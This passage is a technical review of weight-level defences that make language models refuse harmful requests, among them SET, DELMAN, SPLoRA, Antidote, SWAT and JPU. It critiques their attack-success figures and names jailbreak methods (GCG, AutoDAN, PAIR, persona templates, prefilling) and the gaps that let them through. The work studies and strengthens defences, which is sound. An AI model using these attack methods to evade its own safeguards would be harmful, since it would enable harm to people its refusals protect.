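Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, select individual weights from the whole model. Their project, SafeWeights, ranks weights by a score called Expected Safety Impact:

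$$\text{ESI}(\theta_i) = \left|\,\sigma(\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

Here $S$ is the average probability, according to the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, that the model's answers to harmful requests are safe. The gradient measures how sensitive this average is to each weight. It is hard to compute because the model chooses one token at a time, and a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change which token it chooses. The researchers therefore give the classifier a weighted blend of possible tokens, which changes smoothly with the weights.

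The factor $\sigma$ is a standard deviation used to estimate how far fine-tuning would move a weight. A single weight in one saved model has no standard deviation, so $\sigma$ presumably describes all the weights in the same matrix. If so, it affects comparisons between matrices but not the ranking of weights within one.

In a test of the ranking, adding random noise to the top 1% of weights in Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised attack success on HarmBench from 15.3% to 59.1%, compared with 37.6% for weights chosen by SNIP and 15.6% for weights chosen at random. In standard models, many high-scoring weights were in the middle layers, in MLPs and in the attention matrices that produce the content passed between tokens. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs, the late layers mattered more.

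Safety Enhancement Tuning, or SET, trains the top 1% of weights on 800 harmful requests with safe responses, for 100 steps, and freezes the rest. The researchers tested it on base models. The table shows attack success after training on short refusals:

| Base model | HarmBench, before | Random 1% | LoRA | SET | All weights | WildJailbreak, before | SET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.4% | 61.2% | 31.8% | 7.2% | 6.0% | 77.2% | 20.1% |
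| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.1% | 46.2% | 23.4% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 67.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 32.7% | 18.4% | 5.2% | 4.0% | 62.5% | 14.3% |

The paper describes these as reductions of over 50%. This is true of the relative reductions, which ranged from 66% to 93% across all models, tests and training sets. But in percentage points, all four reductions for Llama-3-8B were below 50.

WildJailbreak combines harmful requests with jailbreak tactics that users had tried, so it tests attacks that the training on plain requests did not include. However, the prompts were fixed in advance rather than optimised against the edited models. The judge also counted an attack as successful only if the answer fully carried out the request, so partly harmful answers counted as safe.

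Training 1% of the weights worked almost as well as training all of them. The gap was between 1.2 and 1.6 points in all twelve comparisons, which is surprisingly consistent for this kind of test. LoRA did far worse than either, perhaps because its settings were poorly suited to such a short run.

These results are weaker evidence of how much SET would improve a model that already refuses most harmful requests, because the base models had so much room to improve. The researchers report that SET hardly changed scores in maths, general knowledge and coding, but they measured this on instruction-tuned models, whereas the safety gains came from base models.

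The same score also helped protect refusal during harmless fine-tuning. When only the lowest-scoring 10% of weights were trained on news, medical or maths tasks, attack success on HarmBench rose by at most 1.1 points. Training a random 10% raised it by 8.8 to 11.4 points.

### DELMAN: tying harmful words to a refusal

DELMAN, the method of Wang, Weng and colleagues, draws on research on correcting facts in language models. It edits the second matrix $W$ of an MLP, which turns neuron activities $k$ into the output $v = Wk$. It treats $k$ as a key that a harmful word activates, and changes $W$ so that this key produces a refusal.

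GPT-4 first picks out the harmful word or phrase in each request and writes five sentences containing it. The average neuron activity at that word gives the key. The method then searches for an output $v^*$ that would make the model reply "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that", using 25 gradient steps with the model's weights frozen. A penalty discourages any change in the model's answer to a neutral question such as "What is a bomb?" Finally, a formula gives the new matrix:

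$$W_{\text{new}} = W + R K^\top (C + K K^\top)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K$ are the keys, and $R$ holds the differences between the desired and current outputs. $C$ summarises the keys that occur in Wikipedia text and limits changes in directions common in ordinary text.

Suppose there is one key with a squared length of 9, and $C$ is the identity matrix. The edit then moves the output for that key $9/(1+9)$, or 90%, of the way to its target. A key at right angles to it produces the same output as before. Real keys overlap, so an edit for one word also affects others.

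Wang, Weng and colleagues edited layers 7 and 8, which they took from the research on editing facts, so they did no search for safety-related layers. They used 200 HarmBench requests for the edit and tested the models on three other datasets as well. Attack success on Vicuna fell sharply on all four:

| Attack | HarmBench (used for the edit) | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
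| GCG | 92% → 11% | 89% → 2% | 89% → 17% | 94% → 1% |
| AutoDAN | 69% → 4% | 78% → 2% | 73% → 8% | 83% → 5% |
| PAIR | 80% → 10% | 75% → 5% | 77% → 11% | 86% → 5% |

On Llama 2, the only attack that still worked was GCG, which succeeded on 1% of MaliciousInstruct requests. In the same comparison, GCG attacks on Vicuna with LED succeeded on 3% of HarmBench requests but 34% of JailbreakBench requests, so DELMAN generalised better in that case.

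The datasets are less independent than they appear. The researchers found that harmful words from different datasets activate very similar keys, which they say is why the edit transfers. Requests that avoid such words, through slang or encoding, would be a harder test. The paper also leaves unclear whether the attacks were adaptive, since it describes generating prompts for "each model under test", which could mean the original models rather than the edited ones.

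In a control experiment, the researchers tied the refusal to the third-to-last word of each request, whether or not it was harmful. GCG's success rate on Llama 2 stayed between 1% and 3%, almost as low as with harmful words. But the MT-Bench score fell to 5.09, compared with 6.31 for the normal edit and 6.89 for the original model. Choosing harmful words seems to limit the damage to ordinary answers more than it improves the defence.

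Vicuna's MT-Bench score rose slightly, from 6.77 to 6.84. The paper also gives scores for seven other tasks, but at least one set looks wrong. It reports 98% on GSM8K for unedited Vicuna-7B, whereas Hasan and colleagues measured about 6% for an earlier version. The most obvious risk of tying words to a refusal is that the model will refuse harmless questions that mention something dangerous, and none of the eight tests was designed to catch this.

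*EVA* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to newer language models and to models that process images. MT-Bench scores fell by 0.58 points for Mistral-7B, 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B. LED lowered each model's score more in the same tests, by between 0.50 and 0.95 points.

For images, EVA also edits the key of the image region that receives most attention from the harmful word. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the success rate of one set of image-and-text attacks fell from 53% to 42% when the researchers edited only text keys, and to 13% when they also edited image keys. With VLGuard, a fine-tuning defence, it was 6%. The researchers found that editing one image region was enough and that editing too many led to over-refusal.

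### What an edit adds and what it costs

Pruning can only set a weight to zero, while an edit can raise it, lower it or reverse its sign. This makes editing better suited to teaching a response the model doesn't already have. SET, for example, taught base models to refuse, even though most base models rarely do so, which leaves pruning little to strengthen. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes an intermediate method that learns which attention heads to scale and by how much. Scaling a head by zero would amount to deleting it.

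ESI can ignore the sign of the gradient because SET can give the weights new values. SET only needs to find the sensitive weights, and training then determines which way to move them. B-TAP had to keep the sign because it could only move each weight to zero.

In return, someone has to supply the wanted response and compute gradients to reach it. Three of the four methods also train the model's weights:

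| Method | Material for the edit | What changes | Does it avoid retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LED | 200 requests with safe responses | Six layers in Llama 2, eight in Mistral | No, but it trains fewer layers |
| Layer-AdvPatcher | Harmful answers from an unsafe copy | Parts of two layers | No, it needs two training runs |
| SET | 800 requests with safe responses | 1% of all weights | No, but the run is short |
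| DELMAN | 200 requests and one refusal sentence | One matrix in each of two layers | Yes, a formula sets the new weights |

Even DELMAN needs optimisation to find a target output for each harmful word. In Llama 2 7B, the two matrices it edits hold about 90 million weights, or 1.3% of the model. That is roughly a thousand times as many weights as B-TAP removes. SET changes a similar share of the model to DELMAN.

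The quality of the refusal depends on the examples. DELMAN teaches one stock sentence, which is clear but doesn't explain anything or offer a safer alternative. Qi, Wu and colleagues also trained SET on longer responses that explain why a request is harmful. Attack success on HarmBench was higher than with short refusals, at 20.3% compared with 7.2% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Editing layers to make a model refuse also leaves the knowledge behind harmful answers in place. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this about LED and suggest that refusal and harmful knowledge are in different parts of the model. Prefilling would be a natural way to test how much this matters, but it was not among the five attacks used to test LED or the three used to test DELMAN.

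## Filtering out fine-tuning changes that weaken safety

Methods such as SET and DELMAN change a model to make it refuse more. Most people fine-tune a model for other purposes, such as better reasoning or summaries, but the training can weaken refusal as a side effect. A defender can look for the damage in the changes that fine-tuning made and leave the rest of the model alone.

### Why harmless training can weaken refusal

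Du, Fan and colleagues (*Toward Secure Tuning*, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat 7B on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 ordinary dialogues. The attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose from 0.9% to 33.6%, averaged over two sets of requests. On four kinds of jailbreak prompt, the average rose from 8.7% to 75.0%. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) also found that fine-tuning Llama 2 models on ordinary tasks made them much more vulnerable to jailbreak instructions.

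To see what had changed inside the model, Du and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of requests that differed by as few words as possible. For example, one request asked for a script to exploit software weaknesses, and its partner asked for one to improve software security. Using half the pairs, they trained a small classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests by the model's internal state at the end of the request. On the other half, the classifier was right 99% of the time for the original model but only 80.5% for the fine-tuned one. A new classifier trained on the fine-tuned model was right every time.

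The fine-tuned model therefore still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but it represented the difference in another way. If refusal depends on the original representation, the model could fail to refuse a request that it still represents as harmful. *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* (2024) describes a similar failure after a fine-tuning attack on Llama 2. According to the paper, early layers distinguish ethical requests from unethical ones, middle layers link the unethical ones to words such as "Sorry", and both the attack and jailbreak prompts break that link.

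This drift is probably only part of the explanation. After fine-tuning, the original classifier's accuracy fell less on Llama 3 (to 89.5%) than on Llama 2, but attack success rose more on Llama 3.

### The update and LoRA

The fine-tuning update is the difference between the new weights and the old ones:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{original}}$$

Setting part of the fine-tuning update $\Delta W$ to zero returns those weights to their original values, whereas zeroing the weights themselves would also delete whatever the original model used them for. Filtering the update can therefore do little harm to the abilities the model had before fine-tuning, though it may remove some of what fine-tuning added.

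Even crude filters can help. *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* reports that storing the fine-tuning update less precisely helped preserve refusal. In *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* (2024), randomly dropping changes made fine-tuned models less harmful, but the results were unstable because a random choice can miss the changes that matter.

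LoRA (low-rank adaptation) stores the update in a compact form. The original matrix stays frozen, and training adjusts two thin matrices whose product is the update:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + BA$$

Each of Llama 2 7B's 4,096 × 4,096 attention matrices holds 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ is 4,096 × 8 and $A$ is 8 × 4,096, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as the original matrix. Deleting the pair restores that matrix exactly.

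### Safe Pruning LoRA

Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, delete whole LoRA updates from selected layers. Their method, SPLoRA, needs no harmful examples and no further training, but it does need the weights of both the chat model and its base version. Subtracting one from the other gives a matrix $M$ for each layer, which records how alignment training changed that layer. The method then projects the LoRA update onto the directions in $M$ and measures what is left over:

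$$P = M(M^\top M)^{-1}M^\top, \qquad d = \lVert \Delta W - P\,\Delta W \rVert_F$$

Suppose alignment training changed a layer's outputs only along the direction (1, 0). An update of (3, 0) lies along that direction, so its distance $d$ is 0. An update of (3, 4) projects to (3, 0), so its distance is 4. Ao and colleagues hypothesise that layers with large distances weaken safety.

They convert the distances into a score called E-DIEM (Empirical Dimension Insensitive Euclidean Metric):

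$$\text{E-DIEM}_i = \frac{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}{\text{IQR}(d)}\,\bigl(d_i - \bar{d}\bigr)$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average distance over all layers, IQR is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest distances. The older measure, DIEM, uses a theoretical average for random data and divides by the variance, which a few extreme layers can inflate.

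SPLoRA removes the ten updates with the highest E-DIEM scores. E-DIEM subtracts the same number from every layer's distance and multiplies the results by the same factor. This doesn't change how the layers rank, so SPLoRA would remove the same ten updates if it used the plain distance. For example, distances of 2, 3, 4 and 11 become −3, −2, −1 and 6 times a constant, and the last layer still ranks first.

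The projection has two more serious problems. An update and its exact opposite get the same distance, so an update that reversed alignment training would score 0 and stay in the model. Also, if $M$ is square and has an inverse, the formula reduces to $P = I$, and every distance is zero. Llama 2's attention matrices are square, and the differences between the chat and base versions almost certainly have inverses. The reported scores are not zero, so they presumably come from an approximation that the paper doesn't describe.

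In most of the tests, the training data mixed 1,000 harmless examples with 100 harmful ones. This table gives attack success, and the last column gives ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer:

| Model and training data | Original | LoRA | SPLoRA | ROUGE-1, LoRA → SPLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, dialogue summaries + harmful | 5.2% | 25.3% | 6.9% | 31.0 → 30.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, same data | 6.2% | 22.5% | 5.7% | 30.9 → 31.1 |
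| Llama-3-8B, same data | 6.6% | 23.5% | 8.9% | 35.4 → 37.8 |
| Gemma-7B, same data | 9.3% | 70.5% | 25.6% | 32.6 → 34.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca + harmful | 15.5% | 80.8% | 7.2% | 24.3 → 25.3 |
| Gemma-7B, Alpaca + harmful | 25.6% | 85.3% | 14.3% | 27.6 → 27.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca only | – | 25.2% | 4.6% | 24.6 → 25.0 |

SPLoRA removed most of the damage to safety in every row, and task performance either barely changed or improved. These results seem to be for plain harmful requests, since the paper names no jailbreak prompts and uses "attack" to mean harmful examples in the training data.

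Some of the figures are hard to interpret. The unmodified Llama 2 scores 5.2% in one test and 15.5% in another, so the test requests or the scoring must have differed. With Alpaca data, the filtered model was safer than the original, which is surprising for a method that only restores original weights. In the harmless-data test, SPLoRA's average harmfulness score is 0.79, which is below the scale's minimum of 1. Ao and colleagues also relied on a test that looks for refusal phrases, but their list includes "Hello!" and "OpenAI", neither of which is a refusal.

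The number of deleted updates made little difference. Attack success on Llama 2 was 7.9% with five deleted, 6.9% with ten, 7.6% with fifteen and 8.6% with twenty. Ao and colleagues did not try deleting ten updates at random, so it isn't clear how much the distance measure contributes.

SafeLoRA, a related method, gives some idea of how SPLoRA might perform against jailbreak prompts. It uses the same kind of projection but replaces the flagged updates with their projected versions. In tests by Ao and colleagues, it was only slightly less safe than SPLoRA on the Llama models. When Du and colleagues applied SafeLoRA to Llama 2 after reasoning training, attack success fell from 33.6% to 18.6% on plain requests and from 75.0% to 54.6% on jailbreak prompts. Success on jailbreak prompts was still far above the original 8.7%, and reasoning accuracy dropped from 66.0% to 57.2%.

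Ao and colleagues also report that SPLoRA cut response time by about 12% on Llama 2. Even without pruning, a developer can remove LoRA's extra computation by adding $BA$ to the original matrix once, after training.

### Antidote

The earlier *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) filters weights by how they respond to harmful text. It is meant for companies that fine-tune models on data their customers upload, which may contain harmful examples. The company keeps the weights, so it can filter the model before anyone uses it.

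After fine-tuning, Antidote computes Wanda scores on 2,000 harmful requests with harmful answers and zeroes the highest-scoring weights. The paper doesn't specify whether this covers the whole model or only the LoRA matrices. The second is more likely, because the default is to delete 20% of the weights, and losing the top fifth by Wanda score would normally wreck a model. (The actual default may have been 10%, since that setting reproduces the main results exactly.)

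Huang and colleagues gave the base version of Llama 2 7B its own safety training, then fine-tuned it to judge whether film reviews were positive. They tested it on 1,000 plain harmful requests and no jailbreak prompts. The share of answers that a classifier flagged as harmful was:

| Harmful share of training data | No defence | Antidote |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.3% | 52.9% |
| 5% | 76.7% | 61.2% |
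| 10% | 79.0% | 61.2% |
| 20% | 79.4% | 64.6% |
| 50% | 80.2% | 64.5% |

Antidote undid roughly half the damage from training on harmful examples and had no effect after training on clean data. The model was not very safe to begin with. In another test, the learning rate was so low that the model barely learned its task, and 52.8% of its answers were still harmful. These tests therefore provide little evidence about whether Antidote can protect a model that normally refuses harmful requests.

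When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the share of harmful answers fell from 80.3% to 64.8% for Mistral-7B and from 80.9% to 59.4% for Gemma-7B. Accuracy on the film reviews fell by about two points or less in all three models. Accuracy fell more on harder tasks. Llama 2's accuracy on school maths problems went from 21.9% to 16.1%, a relative drop of over a quarter.

The main argument for filtering after training is that it should work however the training was done. Huang and colleagues compared Antidote with two defences that act during fine-tuning, Lisa and LDIFS. At the highest learning rate, 77.3% of answers were harmful with Lisa and 78.5% with LDIFS, almost as many as with no defence (79.8%). Antidote reduced the figure to 68.8% and took under three minutes on one H100 graphics processor.

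Antidote is less targeted than its description suggests. When the researchers computed the scores on harmless data instead of harmful data, the average share of harmful answers rose only from 67.4% to 68.5%. Most of the benefit seems to come from deleting high-scoring weights, whichever data is used to score them. Antidote doesn't use a set difference to exclude the weights that ordinary answers need, which may also explain the loss in maths.

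### SWAT: training the robust modules first

SWAT (Security-oriented Warm-up Tuning), a method from Du and colleagues, tries to keep fine-tuning from weakening the model's safety. It acts during fine-tuning and removes nothing from the finished model. It uses pruning only as a test to sort the model's attention matrices into "robust" and "non-robust" modules.

For this test, the researchers set half the rows or half the columns of a matrix to zero and ran the paired requests through the damaged model. They then measured how far the accuracy of the original classifier fell:

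$$\delta = C(h) - \overline{C(h_{\text{pruned}})}$$

Here $C$ is the classifier's accuracy, $h$ is the model's internal states, and the bar marks an average over the different halves. A module is called robust if $\delta$ is close to zero, meaning that damaging it hardly affects how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests. The label doesn't indicate whether a module resists attack or supports harmful answers. The researchers tested only attention matrices, not MLPs.

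Modules in later layers were more robust. Modules that were robust individually could be sensitive in combination, so the researchers searched for a set that was robust as a whole. They added modules from the last layers back towards the middle, and stopped when accuracy fell by more than half a percentage point. The final sets contained 28% of the attention modules in Llama 2, 19% in Llama 3 and 11% in Qwen2.

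SWAT first trains only the robust modules, for 4 passes through the data in Llama 2 and 16 in the other two models. It then trains all the attention modules as usual. This is meant to let the robust modules absorb much of the early learning, so that the others have less to change. Measurements of the updates supported this, as the non-robust modules had moved less from their original values after SWAT than after standard training.

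The table separates plain requests from jailbreak prompts. The plain requests came from AdvBench and CatQA, and the jailbreaks were two hand-written kinds plus AutoDAN and PAIR. Each cell gives average attack success before fine-tuning, after standard fine-tuning and after SWAT:

| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.9% / 33.6% / 21.4% | 8.7% / 75.0% / 31.0% |
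| Llama 2 7B, training all weights without LoRA | 0.9% / 66.4% / 30.0% | 8.7% / 75.7% / 37.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.4% / 24.1% / 18.2% | 8.0% / 78.8% / 38.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.3% / 45.5% / 35.0% | 5.0% / 84.2% / 29.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 5.9% / 48.6% / 27.3% | 25.4% / 79.3% / 70.2% |

Averaged across all six tests, SWAT lowered attack success from 61.2% to 27.8% for Llama 2 7B, from 71.3% to 31.4% for Llama 3 and from 69.1% to 55.9% for Qwen2. Reasoning accuracy stayed within one point of standard fine-tuning. The Llama models improved most against jailbreak prompts, where Qwen2 improved little. Even for Llama 2 7B, PAIR's success rate fell only from 68% to 62%. The paper doesn't specify whether PAIR and AutoDAN built their prompts against each fine-tuned model, so these may not have been adaptive attacks.

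These rates come from a refusal-phrase test, which probably overstates the harm in some cases. After SWAT, the test counted 37% of Llama 3's replies to AdvBench requests as successful attacks, but GPT-4o rated the replies only 1.73 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

The choice of modules matters. When Du and colleagues warmed up a random set of the same size, average attack success was 60.6% for Llama 2 and 68.6% for Llama 3, almost as high as with standard fine-tuning. Longer standard training didn't help either. But the robust sets all lie in the second half of the model, so a simple rule such as "train the late layers first" might work as well as the search. In a separate test, training only the first four layers gave attack success rates of 34% to 78% across the three models, compared with 14% to 18% for the last four.

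Adding 1,000 safety examples to the training data is a simpler defence. In Llama 2, it did better than SWAT on plain requests (4.6% attack success against 21.4%) but worse on jailbreak prompts (50.6% against 31.0%). Using both gave 3.2% on plain requests and 35.6% on jailbreak prompts. SWAT was much weaker when the training data included 100 harmful examples, with attack success of 53.2% on plain requests and 53.5% on jailbreak prompts, compared with 59.1% and 71.0% after standard fine-tuning. SWAT also takes 1.3 to 2.1 times as long as standard fine-tuning.

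Nobody appears to have built a filter that deletes changes to non-robust modules. The model at the end of SWAT's first stage gives an idea of how one would perform, because only its robust modules have changed. For Llama 2, the average attack success rate was 12.1%, not far above the original 6.1%. But reasoning accuracy was 41.2%, no better than before training, so such a filter would probably remove the new skill along with the damage to safety.

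## New jailbreaks against models with harmful weights already suppressed

The weights of a pruned, edited or filtered model stay the same until the next release, but attackers can keep changing their prompts. In *JPU*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks that still worked on a model trained to forget harmful answers. These jailbreaks seemed to rely on weights that plain harmful requests hardly used. The researchers' method, Jailbreak Path Unlearning (JPU), keeps searching for jailbreaks that work and retrains the weights they use. It worked well on Llama 2 and much less well on Llama 3.

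### Fixed, unseen and adaptive tests

A fixed test set, a collection of prompts prepared in advance, makes defences easy to compare, but it only shows whether a model resists those particular prompts, and they become less informative as they age. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried three well-known persona templates on GPT-4o with 100 harmful goals. None of the templates worked for any goal, although plain requests succeeded for seven. A different kind of template, with more attempts allowed, succeeded for 98. A test set made up of persona templates would have made GPT-4o look almost perfectly safe.

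An unseen attack is one the defender did not use when building the defence, so it tests whether the protection generalises. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Eraser*, trained Llama 2 Chat 7B to refuse successful prompts from three attack methods and left out a fourth, PAP, which rewrites requests in persuasive language. Afterwards, the three familiar attacks succeeded on 0–10% of AdvBench requests and PAP on 14%, down from 67%, so most of the protection carried over. But another defence, which had not trained on prompts from any of the four methods, held the first three to at most 13% while PAP succeeded 56% of the time, which shows that a defence can resist several unseen attacks and still be vulnerable to another.

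An adaptive attack targets the defended model itself, so it tests whether the defence holds when the attacker can respond to it. A successful attack proves that the defence can fail, but if the attack fails, the attacker may just not have tried hard enough.

### Eraser and CKU

The model that Wang and colleagues examined had been through Eraser, the defence that Lu and colleagues proposed. Eraser is an unlearning method, which means it trains a model to make certain answers less likely. The researchers took harmful answers to AdvBench requests from an uncensored model and added random text around each request to imitate a jailbreak. The loss has three parts:

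$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\ \gamma + \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{know}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}$$

The first part lowers the log-probability of the harmful answers. The second preserves what the model knows about things mentioned in them, such as chemicals with legitimate uses, and the third preserves its refusals. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 2, so the forgetting stops once the log-probability reaches −2. If this is an average per token, a typical token of a harmful answer still has a probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. (The printed formula adds up the tokens' log-probabilities instead, but then the whole answer would still have a probability of 14%, which is very high for an answer the model is supposed to have forgotten.) Eraser therefore makes a set of harmful answers less likely but falls short of erasing the knowledge behind them.

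Lu and colleagues also ran a control relevant to pruning, in which they trained the model to unlearn random strings of tokens without the two protective parts of the loss. The success rate of one persona template fell from 19.6% to 5.4%, while average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell by about two points. When they restored the protective parts, accuracy recovered and attack success returned to 19.0%. General damage can evidently make a model look safer. Such damage doesn't explain Eraser's result, though, because the full method cut attack success to 0.6% without lowering average accuracy.

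In *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (CKU), Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) limited which weights unlearning could change. They used SNIP scores on ordinary instructions to find the most important 80% of the weights in selected MLP layers, froze those, and used the rest to unlearn harmful answers. The ranking may not matter much. When they chose the weights at random, GCG's success rate was 2.16% instead of 1.20%, or nine successes instead of five on 417 test prompts. Average accuracy was less than half a point lower, a loss that Li and colleagues describe as considerable.

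### The weights that successful jailbreaks used

Wang and colleagues gave the Eraser-treated model plain harmful requests and jailbreaks that still worked. They used SNIP to find the most important weights for each kind of prompt, then measured how much the two sets overlapped in each layer. They found very little overlap in the middle layers and concluded that the jailbreaks bypassed the treatment by using weights it had not targeted.

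They then traced how influence passed from layer to layer, using a method from Li, Li and colleagues (2026). *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* introduced the method to make models forget images and text. They compared the resulting routes by intersection over union (the Jaccard index). Different jailbreaks took different routes through the middle layers, but towards the end of the model these routes increasingly matched those of plain harmful requests.

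This evidence identifies weights that are important while a jailbreak succeeds, but doesn't show that the jailbreak would fail without them. The researchers could have tested this by disabling those weights in the Eraser-treated model and trying the same prompts again.

Both findings also have more ordinary explanations. Jailbreak prompts are often long and may contain code or role-play, so they would probably use different middle-layer weights from a one-line request even if the task were harmless. Putting harmless tasks into the same templates would show how much of the difference comes from the template. The late convergence is unsurprising, since both kinds of prompt lead to similar answers.

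Calling some weights "erased" is also problematic because Eraser trains the model through LoRA and doesn't select particular weights for forgetting. Wang and colleagues inferred the erased region from the weights that plain harmful requests use, but comparing the weights before and after Eraser would have shown directly which ones changed most.

### Tracing routes back from "Sure"

JPU begins with about 200 jailbreak prompts, built from existing templates and suffixes. Their harmful requests come from AdvB-Short, a selection of 50 AdvBench requests. Training then runs in repeated cycles.

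First, the method samples prompts and computes the model's loss on a stock refusal, such as "I cannot assist", for each one. If the loss is above 0.5, it keeps the prompt and creates variations of it. If the loss is averaged over tokens, 0.5 corresponds to a probability of $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%, per token. This check quickly finds prompts that probably work, but a model that refused in different words could also have a high loss.

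The next step looks for the weights involved. It starts from the model's score for the token "Sure", a common opening for a compliant answer, and works back through the MLPs from the last layer to the middle ones. Each connection gets a flow score:

$$\text{Flow} = |W| \cdot |A \cdot \nabla A|$$

Here $W$ is the weight, $A$ is the activity of the neuron and $\nabla A$ is the gradient of the "Sure" score with respect to that activity. A connection with a weight of 0.5, on a neuron with an activity of 2 and a gradient of 0.3, scores $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. If the same connection scores 0.1 on ordinary text, the difference is 0.2. JPU selects the 5% of connections with the largest differences, which serves a similar purpose to the set difference in targeted pruning.

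Finally, the method trains the selected connections to produce a refusal and to bring the model's internal state closer to its average state on safe examples. A separate loss on ordinary text protects usefulness. The update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\bigl(m \odot \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} + \lambda\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ sets the importance of ordinary text, and $m$ is 1 for selected connections and 0 for all others. Only the safety part of the update is limited to 5% of the connections, since the ordinary-text part can change every weight. The selection is also new in each cycle, so over a whole training run the safety updates could reach far more than 5%.

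JPU starts from "Sure", but a harmful answer can begin in many other ways, and with prefilling the attacker writes the opening instead of the model. Wang and colleagues did not test prefilling. JPU may therefore share a weakness of ordinary safety training, which Qi and colleagues found mostly affects the first few tokens.

The researchers decided against pruning the routes. They argue that pruning only suppresses activity, so it can't guide the model towards a constructive refusal, and that it risks making the model less capable. But they didn't test either claim. They compared JPU with five altered versions of itself, none of which set the selected weights to zero, so it isn't known how much worse pruning would have been.

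### Results on 70,000 jailbreak prompts

The main test used MIX-JAIL, a set of about 70,000 prompts that Wang and colleagues built from six attack methods. Attack success was as follows:

| Defence | Llama 2 Chat 7B | Llama 3 Instruct 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.15% | 16.43% |
| Eraser | 14.76% | 15.90% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.15% | 14.80% |
| CKU | 8.15% | 14.10% |
| JPU | 4.44% | 12.20% |

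JPU did best on both models, cutting attack success by 79% on Llama 2 but by only 26% on Llama 3. The other defences were also much less effective on Llama 3. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it is a reason not to assume that results from Llama 2 will carry over to newer models.

The test is also less varied than its size suggests. It pairs each of 1,481 templates and suffixes with each of the 50 AdvB-Short requests, giving 74,050 prompts before filtering. Three of the six methods supplied 1,444 of the 1,481, so the other three hardly affect the average.

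An average over prompts also understates what a persistent attacker could do. At 4.44%, each request still has about 66 prompts that work. If successes were independent, an attacker who tried 16 prompts at random would have a better than even chance:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0444)^{16} \approx 0.52$$

Successes probably cluster on certain requests and templates, so the true chance could be quite different. Luo and Han avoid this problem by fixing the number of attempts and counting a goal as jailbroken if any attempt succeeds.

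Wang and colleagues followed CKU in using a refusal-phrase test. This test is especially ill-suited to JPU, which trains the model to give the stock refusals that the test detects. A second judge that assessed the content of the answers would have made the results more convincing.

The comparison with CKU needs some caution too. CKU's figures on the older attacks are identical to those in the original CKU paper, so only its figures on the mixed set are new. Wang and colleagues also describe CKU as protecting neurons linked to safety, but it protects weights that matter for ordinary answers. If they rebuilt it from their own description, they may have tested a different method.

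JPU reduced over-refusal on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The refusal rate fell from 28.8% to 22.4% for Llama 2 (16 fewer refusals) and from 3.2% to 1.6% for Llama 3 (4 fewer). Both kinds of targeted pruning had usually increased over-refusal. With CKU, the rates were 25.56% and 5.11%, but neither is possible with 250 prompts, so they may come from a different version of the test. JPU lowered MT-Bench scores by only 0.07 points for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.

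### How many of the attacks were new?

Five of the six attack methods in MIX-JAIL also supplied prompts for JPU's training. The sixth, JailBroken, provided 24 of the 1,481 templates. Both the training and the test took their harmful requests from AdvB-Short. Wang and colleagues describe the training templates as held out, so the exact prompts may differ, but the test mostly measures resistance to new examples of familiar attacks.

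They give separate results for three of the methods on Llama 2, in an experiment on which layers to train:

| Layers trained | GPTFuzzer (used in training) | ReNeLLM (used in training) | JailBroken (not used) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 10.51% | 36.67% | 4.17% |
| 11 to 20 | 1.22% | 24.92% | 15.97% |
| Last four | 3.58% | 17.66% | 18.75% |
| Middle to last (JPU) | 0.08% | 12.51% | 3.19% |

JPU's usual choice of layers did best in every column. Training only the early layers did worst against both familiar methods, but it worked almost as well as full JPU against the unfamiliar one. The best layers to train may therefore depend on the attack. Without figures for the undefended model against each method, readers can't tell how much JPU reduced JailBroken's success.

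The older attacks are a better test of generalisation. JPU was not trained on AutoDAN, though it was trained on a related attack, AutoDAN-Turbo. On AdvExtent, a set of reworded requests on AdvBench topics, JPU cut AutoDAN's success rate from 27.1% to 11.6% for Llama 2 and from 24.5% to 11.2% for Llama 3. CKU did slightly better on Llama 3, at 9.8%.

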